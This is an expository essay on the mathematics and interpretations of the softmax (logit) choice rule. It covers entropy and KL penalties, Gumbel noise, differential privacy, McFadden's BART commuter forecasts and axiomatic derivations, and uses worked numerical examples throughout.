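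A deeper problem is that, with only two options, the entropy floor fixes the probability of choosing the better one. A floor of 0.5 makes the chooser take it about 80% of the time, whether it is better by one cent or a thousand dollars. Her probability of buying therefore jumps from 0.8 to 0.2 as the price rises past $5. Foley's S-shaped curves need a constant T, and hence a floor that changes with the price. A single floor on her average entropy across all the prices she might face repairs the derivation, since one constraint has one multiplier and T is then the same at every price. But that floor applies to all her choices together, and it is harder to say what enforces it.

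### Defaults and the cost of deliberation

Entropy rewards departures from certainty, whatever the chooser's habits. A more general objective starts from a reference distribution q and charges for departures from it:

Σ p(a)u(a) − T·KL(p‖q).

The same proof, with q(a)exp(u(a)/T) in place of exp(u(a)/T), shows that the best distribution is

p(a) = q(a)exp(u(a)/T) / Σ q(b)exp(u(b)/T).

The maximum value of the objective is T log Σ q(b)exp(u(b)/T). If q is uniform, KL(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so the objective differs from J only by a constant and the solution is the ordinary softmax rule. If q is not uniform, then as the temperature rises, the choice probabilities approach q rather than the uniform distribution. Suppose the chooser's default probabilities are 10% for A, 10% for B and 80% for C. At T = 1 she chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.566, 0.208 and 0.226. An option with a default probability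 of zero is never chosen, however high its payoff.

The penalty also makes the maximum value more sensible, since it always lies between the default's average payoff (0.5 in this example) and the best payoff (3). The ordinary log-sum-exp is 7.309 at T = 5, more than any option is worth, because it includes an entropy bonus.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, attribute the cost of departing from a default to deliberation, which they model as a search. A searcher draws points at random from a reference set until one lands in a smaller target set. If a draw hits the target with probability P, the search takes 1/P draws on average. They require the cost of a search to be a continuous function of P that rises as P falls, and to add up when the searcher narrows the set in stages. Since the probabilities of successive stages multiply, the cost must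 be −T log P for some positive T. When deliberation turns default probabilities q into final probabilities p, this cost is the sum of T·KL(p‖q) and the average, weighted by p, of the cost of searching within each option.

The searcher can sample exactly from the distribution above by drawing an option from the default, accepting it with probability exp((u(a) − m)/T), where m is the best payoff, and drawing again if she rejects it. She does not have to compute the partition function or compare all the options. In the example at T = 1, she always accepts A, accepts B with probability 0.368 and accepts C with probability 0.050. She needs 1.6 draws on average at T = 5, 5.7 at T = 1 and 8.7 at T = 0.5. The average never exceeds 10, the average wait for A. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that as T fell, the number of draws grew roughly in proportion to 1/T, while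 the payoff improved by less and less. Splitting the options more finely would not lengthen the search if the proportions of good and bad ones stayed the same.

The procedure needs a value for m. An overestimate wastes draws, and an underestimate gives the wrong probabilities, so the searcher must know in advance roughly how good the best option could be.

A familiar objection to any theory of costly thinking is that it leads to a regress. Weighing each option's payoff against the cost of evaluating it is a new maximisation problem, which itself takes effort to solve. Ortega and colleagues accept the objection and do not assume that the person solves this new problem. In their account, she works on the original problem until something interrupts her, and only an outside observer describes the result as a balance of payoff against cost.

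This avoids the regress, but the quality of the penalty depends on how well random drawing describes the search. It describes looking for the longest straw in a pile much better than doing arithmetic or searching a sorted list. The cost is also the logarithm of the number of draws, whereas someone who pays for her time would count the draws themselves. Finally, the derivation defines an option's payoff as minus its search cost, plus a constant. If payoffs are sums of money, converting money into search effort at a single rate T is a further assumption, which Ortega and colleagues call central.

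Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, use the rule to model a person accepting or rejecting an AI assistant's edits. The default favours rejection more strongly the more an edit changes the draft, since big changes are hard to check. In one illustration, the required gain is half the square of the distance, so an edit at distance 1 must improve the draft by 0.5 to have an even chance of being accepted, and an edit at distance 3 must improve it by 4.5. The default and the payoff are hard to separate because q·exp(u/T) equals exp((u + T log q)/T). At a single temperature, the model predicts the same decisions whether the person is reluctant to check large edits or dislikes them. The same penalty for departing from a default appears in models of rational inattention and in the training of language models.

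### When randomness is the aim

Expected payoff is an average, so it cannot exceed the largest payoff. Someone with fixed payoffs and no limits on her thinking therefore never gains by randomising, and the reason for including an entropy term must come from outside the payoffs. Two such reasons, an entropy floor and a penalty on deliberation, treat randomness as a shortcoming, while in privacy protection people introduce it on purpose.

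Ted's *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* uses the example of a poll for the best science-fiction book of the year. If the organiser announces the winner and one book has beaten another by a single vote, anyone who knows all the other votes can work out how the last person voted. The exponential mechanism, which the computer scientists Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed, instead picks the winner at random with probability proportional to exp(εQ/(2Δ)), where Q is the score of an outcome and Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score. A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. The mechanism is the softmax rule with T = 2Δ/ε.

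Suppose three books have 30, 20 and 0 votes, and each person votes once, so Δ = 1. With ε = 0.2 the temperature is 10 votes, and the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. If one person switches from the second book to the first, the probabilities become 0.743, 0.224 and 0.033. One person's vote changes each weight by a factor of at most exp(Δ/T), which is exp(ε/2), and changes the partition function by at most the same factor. The probability of any outcome therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(ε), here 1.22. This guarantee is called ε-differential privacy, and it means that seeing the winner tells an observer little about any one vote.

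Accuracy depends on the temperature as before. The chance that the winner falls short of the best score by more than T(log n + t) is at most exp(−t). For three books at T = 10, the shortfall is under 41 votes at least 95% of the time, which is acceptable in a poll of thousands but too large in a poll of fifty. The organiser chooses T in advance, in units of votes, so nobody has to estimate it from the choices. Huang and Kannan warn against using entropy to measure privacy, since more entropy does not always mean more privacy. The privacy guarantee comes from limiting how much one person can change the odds.

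Huang and Kannan also use the variational form to design an auction in which bidders have no incentive to lie about what an outcome is worth to them. The mechanism picks the distribution that maximises the total of the reported values plus T times entropy. Each bidder's price is set so that her average payoff is her true value plus the others' reported values plus T times entropy, less an amount that her own bid does not affect. If she bids honestly, the mechanism maximises exactly this sum, so she cannot raise her average payoff by lying. As ε grows and T falls to zero, the scheme becomes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, the standard honest auction that always picks the outcome with the highest total value.

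### When the tilt is a belief

The same mathematics can describe what someone fears, with no randomness in her choices at all. In the multiplier preferences of the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, a decision maker has a reference belief q about which state of the world will occur, but suspects that it is wrong. She values a gamble with payoff u(s) in state s by supposing that an opponent picks the true probabilities p to hurt her, and that the opponent pays for moving away from q:

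the minimum over p of Σ p(s)u(s) + θ·KL(p‖q).

The worst case is p(s) ∝ q(s)exp(−u(s)/θ), a Gibbs distribution tilted towards bad outcomes, and the gamble is worth −θ log Σ q(s)exp(−u(s)/θ). The parameter θ takes the place of temperature and measures her confidence in q. For example, a gamble that pays 3, 2 or 0 with equal reference probabilities has an average payoff of 1.667. At θ = 1, the worst-case probabilities are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844, and the gamble is worth 0.929, so she prefers a certain payoff of 1. As θ grows, the value rises towards the average, and as θ shrinks, it falls towards the worst payoff, 0.

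Ortega and colleagues obtain the same formula by using a negative inverse temperature. On a web page also called *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega contrasts roulette, where a gambler knows the odds, with horse racing, where a gambler who doubts her own judgement acts as if the odds were against her.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, applies multiplier preferences to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A player who cares somewhat about her partner's payoff may cooperate when she expects cooperation in return. Hashidate finds that she stops cooperating if her confidence in this expectation falls below a certain level, even if the expectation is correct. This happens because the tilt lowers the probability of her partner cooperating that she uses to evaluate her own cooperation.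 For example, if cooperating is worth 3 when the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, and the reference probability that the partner cooperates is 0.8, the pessimistic probability at θ = 2 is 0.47.

Choices between gambles cannot distinguish this fear of a wrong model from a standard form of risk aversion. Someone who trusts q completely but has the utility function −exp(−u/θ) ranks the gambles in the same order.

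### Other penalties, other rules

Ortega and colleagues remark that for any behaviour one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. Deriving the softmax rule from payoff plus entropy therefore explains it only if there is a reason to use Shannon's entropy in particular. Replacing it with a quadratic penalty gives a different rule. Choose p to maximise

Σ p(a)u(a) − (T/2) Σ p(a)².

The value of u(a) − T·p(a) must now be the same for every option the chooser uses, since otherwise she could gain by shifting probability between them. So p(a) = u(a)/T − τ, where the constant τ makes the probabilities add to one, and any option for which this would be negative gets probability zero. Machine learning researchers call this rule sparsemax.

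| Temperature | Softmax: A, B, C | Sparsemax: A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.547, 0.331, 0.122 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 10 | 0.378, 0.342, 0.280 | 0.467, 0.367, 0.167 |

Sparsemax gives C zero probability until the temperature passes 5, while softmax always gives it some chance. Entropy has an infinite slope at zero probability, so including any option with a small enough probability raises the objective. The quadratic penalty has a finite slope there, so a poor enough option is left out. If people sometimes ignore options entirely, sparsemax can describe this behaviour but softmax cannot. However, a single choice of C at T = 2 would refute sparsemax, and a model that gives zero probability to something that happens is awkward to fit to data.

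Both rules belong to a family based on the Tsallis entropies, (1 − Σ p(a)^k)/(k − 1). As k approaches 1, the formula becomes Shannon's entropy, and k = 2 gives the quadratic penalty, up to a constant and a rescaling of T. Any rule with k above 1 can give some options zero probability. For k between 0 and 1, every option keeps a positive probability, and the probability of a bad one falls as a power of its payoff gap, which is slower than exponential decay.

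With any of these alternatives, a third option can affect the odds between two others. Under sparsemax at T = 10, the odds of A over B are 1.27 when C is available and 1.22 when it is not. Under softmax they are 1.11 in both cases. Some arguments that single out Shannon entropy start by requiring that a third option not affect the odds between two others.

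## Choosing the best option under random noise

In a random utility model, the chooser always takes the option that looks best to her at the time. Her choices vary because the options look better on some occasions than on others, whereas the chooser in the previous section picks at random because she values entropy or wants to save effort. Option a looks worth u(a) + ε(a), where u(a) is its payoff and ε(a) is random noise, redrawn for every option on each occasion. The probability of choosing a is therefore the probability that its total is higher than every other option's.

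Each noise distribution leads to its own choice rule. The Gumbel distribution leads to the softmax rule.

### From Gumbel noise to softmax

Gumbel noise of scale T is at or below x with probability

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/T)).

Its most likely value is 0, and its right tail is longer than its left, so large overestimates are more common than large underestimates. Suppose the noise terms are independent and all have this distribution. Write w(a) = exp(u(a)/T) for the softmax weight of option a, so that Z is the sum of the weights.

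Option a's total is at most x when ε(a) is at most x − u(a). This has probability exp(−exp(−(x − u(a))/T)), which equals exp(−w(a)·e^(−x/T)).

The highest total is at most x exactly when every total is at most x. Since the noise terms are independent, the probability of this is the product of the probabilities for the separate options. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is exp(−Z·e^(−x/T)).

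For a to win with a total of x, its own total must be x and all the others must be lower. The density of a's total at x is the derivative of its probability formula, (w(a)/T)·e^(−x/T)·exp(−w(a)·e^(−x/T)). The others are all lower with probability exp(−(Z − w(a))·e^(−x/T)). Multiplying the two gives

(w(a)/T)·e^(−x/T)·exp(−Z·e^(−x/T)),

which is w(a)/Z times the density of the highest total. A density integrates to one, so integrating over all x leaves w(a)/Z, the softmax probability.

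The noise ε has an average of γT, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, and a standard deviation of πT/√6, about 1.28T. (The average of exp(sε) is Γ(1 − sT). Differentiating its logarithm twice at s = 0 gives the variance, T²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²T²/6.) The temperature in this model is therefore about 0.78 times the standard deviation of the noise. If a shopper's valuations fluctuate with a standard deviation of $1, her temperature is about $0.78.

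### Entropy as selected noise

The highest total has cumulative distribution function exp(−Z·e^(−x/T)), which is a Gumbel distribution shifted by T log Z. Its average is T log Z + γT, where γT is the average of each noise term. Subtracting γT from every noise term changes no choices and makes the average highest total exactly T log Z, the log-sum-exp.

For payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 at T = 1, the chosen option's payoff plus noise averages 3.349. Its payoff alone averages 2.635, so its noise averages 0.714. This equals the entropy of the choice probabilities, as the payoff-plus-entropy objective implies. Each noise term averages zero over all occasions, but the chosen option's noise has a positive average because the chooser is more likely to pick an option when its noise is high.

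The factor w(a)/Z in the proof does not depend on x, so the winning total averages 3.349 whichever option wins. An option's average noise when it wins is therefore T times its surprise, which is 3.349 for C and 0.349 for A.

### Every kind of noise has a penalty

The match between noise and entropy is one case of a general result. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved it in order to study how players learn in games when random shocks affect their payoffs. Take any noise distribution that has a positive density everywhere and does not depend on the payoffs. The noise terms may be correlated, and they may have different distributions. Provided that the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs, they are the same as those of a chooser who maximises

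Σ p(a)u(a) − V(p)

for some convex penalty V, which becomes infinitely steep as any probability approaches zero.

W(u) is the average highest total. A small increase in u(a) raises W at the rate p(a), because the increase counts only when she chooses a. The choice probabilities are therefore the slopes of W, which is convex because it is an average of maxima. The penalty V(p) is the maximum over u of Σ p(a)u(a) − W(u), called the Legendre transform of W. By a standard theorem, the p that maximises the objective above gives the slopes of W. With Gumbel noise, W is T log Z and V is −T·H(p). For any noise, −V(p) is the average noise of the chosen option.

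The converse fails. Hofbauer and Sandholm's example is the penalty V(p) = −Σ log p(a), which no additive noise can reproduce when there are four or more options. Under additive noise, raising B's payoff must lower A's probability, and must lower it by less when C's payoff is higher, since C has already won some of the occasions on which B would have overtaken A. Each further rival adds another condition, with the sign alternating. A penalty guarantees only that cross-effects are symmetric, meaning that raising B's payoff lowers A's probability at the same rate as raising A's payoff lowers B's.

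Among rules that give each option a weight f(u) and divide by the total, symmetry singles out the exponential. As B's payoff rises, the probability of choosing A falls at a rate of f(u(A))·f′(u(B)) divided by the squared total. For this to equal the rate at which B's probability falls as A's payoff rises, f′/f must be the same at both payoffs, and hence at all payoffs, so f is an exponential. Therefore no noise or penalty produces the rule of choosing in proportion to payoff.

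### Thurstone's normal noise

The idea of choice under noise is older than its link with softmax. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that someone comparing objects, such as two tones for loudness, has a fluctuating impression of each and reports the one that seems stronger. He assumed that the impressions were normally distributed, which gives the rule economists call probit. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes him as treating the normal distribution as provisional, since triangular and other distributions might fit better. Thurstone was unlikely to think of the Gumbel distribution, which became prominent only in 1928, when the statisticians Ronald Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett showed that it is one of three possible limiting distributions for the largest of many random draws.

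With two options, the noise distribution makes little difference. The table gives the probability of choosing the better option when the noise on each has a standard deviation of 1.28, which corresponds to T = 1 in the softmax (logit) rule.

| Payoff gap | Logit | Probit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.709 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9995 |

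If the spread of the normal noise is free to vary, as it is when a researcher fits it to data, the logit and probit curves can be within 0.01 of each other at every gap. Telling them apart would take thousands of choices, even at the gap where they differ most. Their predicted rates of rare mistakes, however, differ by a large factor. At a gap of 10, the chooser takes the worse option once in 22,000 choices under logit and once in about 57 million under probit.

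### When the noise has to be Gumbel

In his 1959 book, Luce derived the softmax rule from an axiom about odds, without any noise. He also included a table showing that its predictions for pairs were virtually identical to Thurstone's, and asked which noise would make the two theories agree exactly. The psychologists Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that Gumbel noise makes them agree for any number of options. Yellott's theorem gives the conditions under which no other noise does.

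The theorem assumes that each option's total is a fixed value plus noise, that the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, and that the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the experiment offers only pairs, some other noise distributions also produce the softmax rule, because a choice between two options depends only on the difference between their noise terms, and several noise distributions give the same distribution of differences. If the experiment also offers three options at a time, only Gumbel noise produces the softmax rule.

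Softmax choice probabilities imply Gumbel noise only if the noise terms are assumed to be independent across options. Adding the same random amount to every option's noise on each occasion changes no choices, so the rule is still softmax, but the noise terms become correlated and need not have a Gumbel distribution.

Yellott also proved that a weaker requirement is enough to single out Gumbel noise. If someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between k identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that her chance of ending up with coffee should not change. Among models of this kind, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k. With Gumbel noise, the best of k coffee totals has the same distribution as a single total with payoff u + T log k, where T log k is the same term that k states of equal energy contribute in physics. Tea and milk also gain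 T log k, so the odds stay the same.

With normal noise, the best of k draws varies less as k grows, and the real difference between the drinks counts for more. If coffee is better than tea by one standard deviation of the noise, someone offered one cup of each takes coffee with probability 0.76, and someone offered a hundred cups of each does so with probability of about 0.95. (It is odd to give identical cups independent noise in the first place, and the softmax rule's trouble with duplicates starts there.)

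None of this shows that real noise follows a Gumbel distribution. Fisher and Tippett's result would justify that assumption if an option's appeal were the best of many independent impressions, but researchers can rarely check this. Gallo (2009), in *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction*, says that econometricians use the distribution mainly for analytical reasons.

### McFadden's commuters

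Around 1960 the economist Jacob Marschak reinterpreted Thurstone's impressions as utilities, which measure how much someone wants each option. Daniel McFadden, drawing on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, then used the model for forecasting. Existing travel models predicted flows between zones of a city from the zones' sizes and the travel times between them, and were little help in assessing a new bus route or railway. McFadden modelled the individual traveller, whose payoff from each way of getting to work depends on its measured features, such as cost and walking time. A proposed option has these features too, so the analyst can calculate its payoff and add its weight to Z.

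*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) estimates one version of the model, with 22 coefficients, from a survey of 771 San Francisco Bay Area workers taken before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system opened. In this model, cutting the daily walk to and from a bus stop by ten minutes doubles the odds of taking the bus over driving. The coefficients are payoffs divided by temperature, so the cost coefficient lets us convert the temperature into money. The temperature equals about 35 minutes of a worker's after-tax pay, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 45 minutes' pay per round trip.

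In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls that the official forecast in 1973 had BART carrying about 15% of work trips, while his team forecast 6.3%. In 1975 it carried 6.2%. According to an editor's comment in the magazine, the official forecast of total ridership for 1975 was also too high, at 258,500 riders against an actual 131,400. McFadden adds that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus.

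In Train's figures, the model predicted that 12.3% of work trips would use BART, reached on foot, by bus or by car, but the share in the sample surveyed after BART opened was 6.8%. The error came from the walkers. The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to BART, and only 0.6%, or four people, did. When Train removed those four people from the sample and walking to BART from the options, the forecast became 6.3% and the actual share 6.2%. The shares for driving, carpools and buses in this reduced comparison also match those in the table that McFadden published in 2001 and Gallo reprints. The famous match therefore leaves out the option that the model got most wrong, and Train could remove it only after commuters had made their choices. The match is also partly luck, because the table gives the 6.3% forecast a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

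The uncorrected forecast of 12.3% was still slightly closer than the official one. Train blamed missing features of the walk to BART and bus walking times that were too short in the data. He also tested whether the softmax rule's treatment of similar options was responsible. Two models that handled similar options differently overpredicted public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the softmax rule, so this treatment was probably not the main cause.

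### Unseen tastes or mistakes

The same formula describes commuters and Thurstone's listeners, but the noise stands for different things. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for McFadden's Nobel prize, contrasts the psychologists' view that individual choice is inherently random with McFadden's view that it is deterministic and the analyst lacks information. In McFadden's view, a commuter may know exactly what she wants, and ε(a) covers everything about her and the option that the analyst has not measured, such as a bad knee or a dislike of crowds. A probability of 0.26 for the bus then means that 26% of commuters with the same recorded features take it.

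On the other reading, ε(a) is a mistake. One of Franke and Degen's interpretations of softmax is that it describes someone who makes random errors when deciding. A probability of 0.26 then means that one person who faces the same choice a hundred times picks the worse option about 26 times. Both sources of randomness can be present at once. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) lists differences between people, cognitive limits, errors and unobserved shocks among the reasons choices look random to an analyst.

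One set of choice frequencies cannot show whether people differ in their tastes or make random errors, but asking the same people twice helps. With probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, people with fixed tastes would give the same answer both times, while people who err independently each time would repeat their answer only 57% of the time. Inconsistent answers do not prove that anyone erred, however. A commuter who drives when it rains and takes the bus when it is dry may be choosing well on both days.

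### Whether log-sum-exp measures welfare

If the noise consists of real tastes, the chooser benefits from it. Her welfare is then the average highest total of payoff plus noise, which equals the log-sum-exp up to a constant. If the noise consists of mistakes, she gets only the payoff of what she chose, so her average welfare is Σ p(a)u(a). In the cost-of-deliberation model, her welfare is the average payoff minus the KL penalty. The table compares the three measures for the running example at T = 1, with an even split as the default.

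| Measure of welfare | A and B available | A, B and C available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise is taste: log-sum-exp | 3.313 | 3.349 |
| Noise is error: average payoff | 2.731 | 2.635 |
| Deliberation is costly: average payoff minus KL cost | 2.620 | 2.250 |

The measures give different answers about whether C should be on the list. If the noise is taste, C helps the few people it suits and harms nobody. If it is error, C is another option people can choose by mistake, and even a slight improvement to it can do harm. Raising C's payoff from 0 to 0.1 lowers the average payoff by about 0.006, because more people pick it instead of A.

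Raising the temperature also moves the two measures in opposite directions. At T = 5 the log-sum-exp rises to 7.309, because people with more varied tastes gain more from choosing for themselves, while the average payoff falls to 1.959. If the noise is taste, a shop with a hundred equally good products is worth T log 100, or about 4.6T, more than a shop with one of them, but if the noise is error, the two shops are worth the same.

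Economists use the taste reading to put a money value on new options. Adding an option that people choose with probability p raises the log-sum-exp by −T log(1 − p), so the analyst needs only the option's share and the temperature. For BART, a share of 6.8% and a temperature of 35 minutes' pay give a benefit of about 2.5 minutes' pay per round trip, averaged over all commuters and treating them as alike. If some riders chose BART because they misjudged the journey, the true benefit would be smaller and could be negative, even though the passenger count would be the same.

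## Which axioms force the exponential form

The entropy derivation assumes that the chooser is rewarded for variety, and the noise derivation assumes that the chooser's valuations fluctuate. An axiomatic derivation uses only the choice probabilities. It lists properties they should have and proves that only one formula has them all. The softmax rule has several such derivations with few premises in common, so anyone who rejects the rule has to find a fault in each.

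### Odds that depend only on the payoff gap

The oldest such axiom, which Luce proposed in 1959, requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is available. A diner who picks soup twice as often as salad when the menu lists only those two must keep that ratio after the restaurant adds prawns. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

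Under IIA, each option can be given a weight equal to its odds against a fixed reference option. In every menu, the odds between any two options are then the ratio of their weights, and each option's probability is its weight divided by the menu's total. But IIA doesn't connect the weights with payoffs. Choosing in proportion to payoff also satisfies IIA. If A, B and C have payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, the odds of A over B are 1.5 whether or not C is available.

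The exponential needs a stronger premise, that the odds depend only on the payoff gap:

p(a)/p(b) = ψ(u(a) − u(b)),

with the same function ψ for every pair and every menu. Now take three options, where the first beats the second by x and the second beats the third by y. The odds of the first over the third are the product of the odds at each step, so

ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y).

A gap of 2 therefore has odds of ψ(1)², a gap of 3 has odds of ψ(1)³, and a gap of one half has odds of √ψ(1), because two such gaps make a gap of 1. The same reasoning gives ψ(d) = ψ(1)^d for every fraction d. If a better option is always more likely, ψ rises with the gap. The formula then holds for irrational gaps too, because there are fractions as close as we like on either side of each one. Setting T = 1/log ψ(1) gives ψ(d) = exp(d/T), which is the softmax rule.

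The argument fails with only two options, because the only constraint is then ψ(d)ψ(−d) = 1, which means that the two probabilities add to one. Many increasing curves satisfy it, including probit. With independent normal noise of standard deviation 1.28 on each payoff, probit gives odds of 2.44 at a gap of 1, 6.40 at a gap of 2 and 19.4 at a gap of 3. If the same odds had to hold among three options A, B and C with payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, the odds of A over C would have to be both 19.4 and 2.44 × 6.40 = 15.6.

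Breitmoser, in *The axiomatic foundation of logit and its relation to behavioral welfare*, objects that the usual foundation assumes the logit curve for pairs and uses IIA only to extend it to larger menus. Breitmoser instead derives the pair rule from "narrow bracketing" (deciding each problem without regard to the others) and the absence of systematic mistakes.

Each of Luce's premises, in this strengthened form, can be challenged. The best-known objection to IIA is that near-duplicates take probability from each other rather than in equal proportion from every option. IIA also requires every probability to be positive, because the odds between two inferior options are undefined for someone who always chooses the best one. McFadden replied that no data can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, and Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) repeat this argument in *Stochastic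 Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*.

The usual defence of the gap premise, that payoff scales have no natural zero, establishes only that the odds can't depend on absolute levels. The premise also requires that the odds not depend on the rest of the menu. Someone might judge each gap against the spread of payoffs on the menu, so that a $1 difference looks large when payoffs are close together and small when they vary widely. Her odds would stay the same if every payoff rose by the same amount, but they would change if a very bad option widened the spread. The premise also treats equal gaps as equally easy to see. Two flights that differ only by $20 in fare get the same odds as two that differ in time, airport and airline and come out $20 apart overall.

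Habits and defaults violate the last premise, that better options are more likely. Breitmoser allows for them by dropping the no-mistakes axiom, which gives a generalised logit rule. The deliberation-cost model also allows for them, because its default distribution q multiplies the odds of a over b by q(a)/q(b), which can make the worse option more likely.

### Two problems that have nothing to do with each other

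Sandomirskiy and colleagues base their derivation on the idea that unrelated decisions should not affect each other. Suppose a quiz has two questions and pays separately for each. We can describe the answers as two separate choices or as one choice among all the combinations, where each combination is worth the sum of its parts. The first premise is that both descriptions give the same probabilities, so the chance of a combination is the product of the chances in the separate problems. The second is that within any list, including a list of combinations, an option is at least as likely as any other that pays the same or less. Options that pay the same must therefore be equally likely. The third is continuity, meaning that tiny changes in payoffs cause only tiny changes in the probabilities.

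Only the softmax rule satisfies all three, and the running example is enough to see why. Suppose that in a side problem, a choice between a prize of 1 and nothing, the chooser takes the prize with probability 0.731. Offer her A, B and C (worth 3, 2 and 0) together with this side problem. Taking A and missing the prize is worth 3, and so is taking B and winning it, so the two combinations must be equally likely:

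p(A) × 0.269 = p(B) × 0.731.

The odds of A over B are therefore 0.731/0.269, or 2.72. If three side problems are added at once, taking A and missing all three prizes is worth as much as taking C and winning all three, so the odds of A over C are 2.72³, or 20.1. One probability from one small problem determines the odds in every other problem. Smaller prizes extend this to fractional payoffs, and continuity extends it to the rest. Continuity also excludes the chooser who always takes the best option.

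Sandomirskiy and colleagues use another example to show how much the premises together restrict choice probabilities. Three options pay 0, 2 and 7, and an analyst sees people choose the worst one 5% of the time. The second premise alone implies only that they choose the best option at least 47.5% of the time. With the other two premises, each unit of payoff must multiply the odds by the same factor w, so 1/(1 + w² + w⁷) = 0.05. This gives w ≈ 1.496, or a temperature of about 2.48, so people choose the middle option 11.2% of the time and the best 83.8%.

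The first premise has two parts. The weaker part, which is easier to accept, requires only that the probabilities in each choice be the same as if that choice were made alone. The stronger part adds that the choices are statistically independent, which is unrealistic if some people are better at quizzes than others. Without independence, the remaining premises allow exactly the mixtures of softmax rules with different temperatures, which economists call random coefficients logit.

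Suppose students answer two questions. Half of them guess, and the other half get each question right five times in six. On average they get two thirds right, but 47% get both right, compared with the 44% that independence implies. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that when options differ on a single payoff scale, good choices in such a mixture can be positively correlated, as they are here, but never negatively correlated. In the 0, 2 and 7 example, 83.8% becomes the minimum share for the best option. If 15% of people choose completely at random and the others almost always take the best option, the worst still gets 5%, but the best gets 90%.

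A mixture of softmax rules generally violates IIA, even though each person in it obeys IIA. If half of a population has T = 0.5 and half has T = 5, the overall odds of A over B are 2.80 when C is available and 2.51 when it is not. The odds are higher with C available because the people who take C come mostly from the T = 5 group, so the T = 0.5 group, which favours A over B more strongly, is over-represented among those who take A or B.

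The theorem also covers outcomes with several quantities, such as a trip's revenue, time, fuel and mileage. The payoff is then a weighted sum of these quantities, where the weights are the prices the driver puts on time, fuel and wear. Sandomirskiy and colleagues do not assume this formula, or that people maximise anything.

#### Where probit fails

Probit must break at least one of the premises, and which one depends on how the noise works. In one version, the chooser lists every combination of options across problems and adds independent normal noise to each combination's payoff. Adding a second problem then changes her choice probabilities in the first. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, she chooses 1 over 0 with probability 0.76 when that is her only problem. When she faces two such problems as a single list with total payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 2, she takes the 1 in the first problem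 with probability 0.79.

In the other version, she draws fresh noise for each problem separately, so the first premise holds by construction, but the second fails. Sandomirskiy and colleagues use three problems with prizes of 9, 6 and 6. Winning both sixes and missing the nine pays 12, yet it is less likely than winning only the nine. Both events have a probability of about one in ten billion, so nobody will ever observe this reversal, but smaller prizes make it observable. With noise of standard deviation 1.28 and prizes of 2.9, 2 and 1, she wins only the 2.9 with probability 0.037 and only the other two, worth 3 together, with probability 0.034.

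#### What the second premise leaves out

I think the comparison of combinations is the least plausible of the three premises for people, though it looks like the mildest. Say a student gets an easy question right 95% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, and each correct answer has a payoff of 1. Getting only the easy one right has the same payoff as getting only the hard one right, so the premise makes the two outcomes equally likely. But the first happens 38% of the time and the second 3%. Under the axioms, difficulty can affect the probabilities only through the size of the payoff gap. A separate temperature for each question would fit the student, but the axioms exclude this.

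The premise that unrelated decisions don't affect each other is also open to doubt. A driver who has earned enough by noon may prefer a short trip in the afternoon. Sandomirskiy and colleagues answer that any analyst who leaves unrelated choices out of a model is already assuming that they don't matter. That is a good reason for analysts to be aware of the premise, but it isn't evidence that the premise holds for drivers.

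### Chance, choice and the entropy bonus

The payoff-plus-entropy objective assigns a value to having a menu, which neither derivation so far does. That value conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' payoffs. This follows from the independence axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: if someone prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

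For options A, B and C with payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 at T = 1, the log-sum-exp is 3.349, yet no gamble over these payoffs can be worth more than 3. Without the entropy bonus, the value is the average payoff, but adding C to a menu of A and B then oddly lowers the menu's value.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by limiting what expected utility theory applies to. The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards and designers often add an entropy bonus to the objective. Pitis distinguishes gambles, whose outcomes are settled by chance events such as a die roll or the weather, from options, among which the agent itself selects. The average is the right value for a gamble, but a set of options can be worth more than any fixed gamble over the same outcomes. The expected utility axioms therefore apply only to gambles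 over plans that contain no randomness of the agent's own, and further axioms have to determine the value of a set of options.

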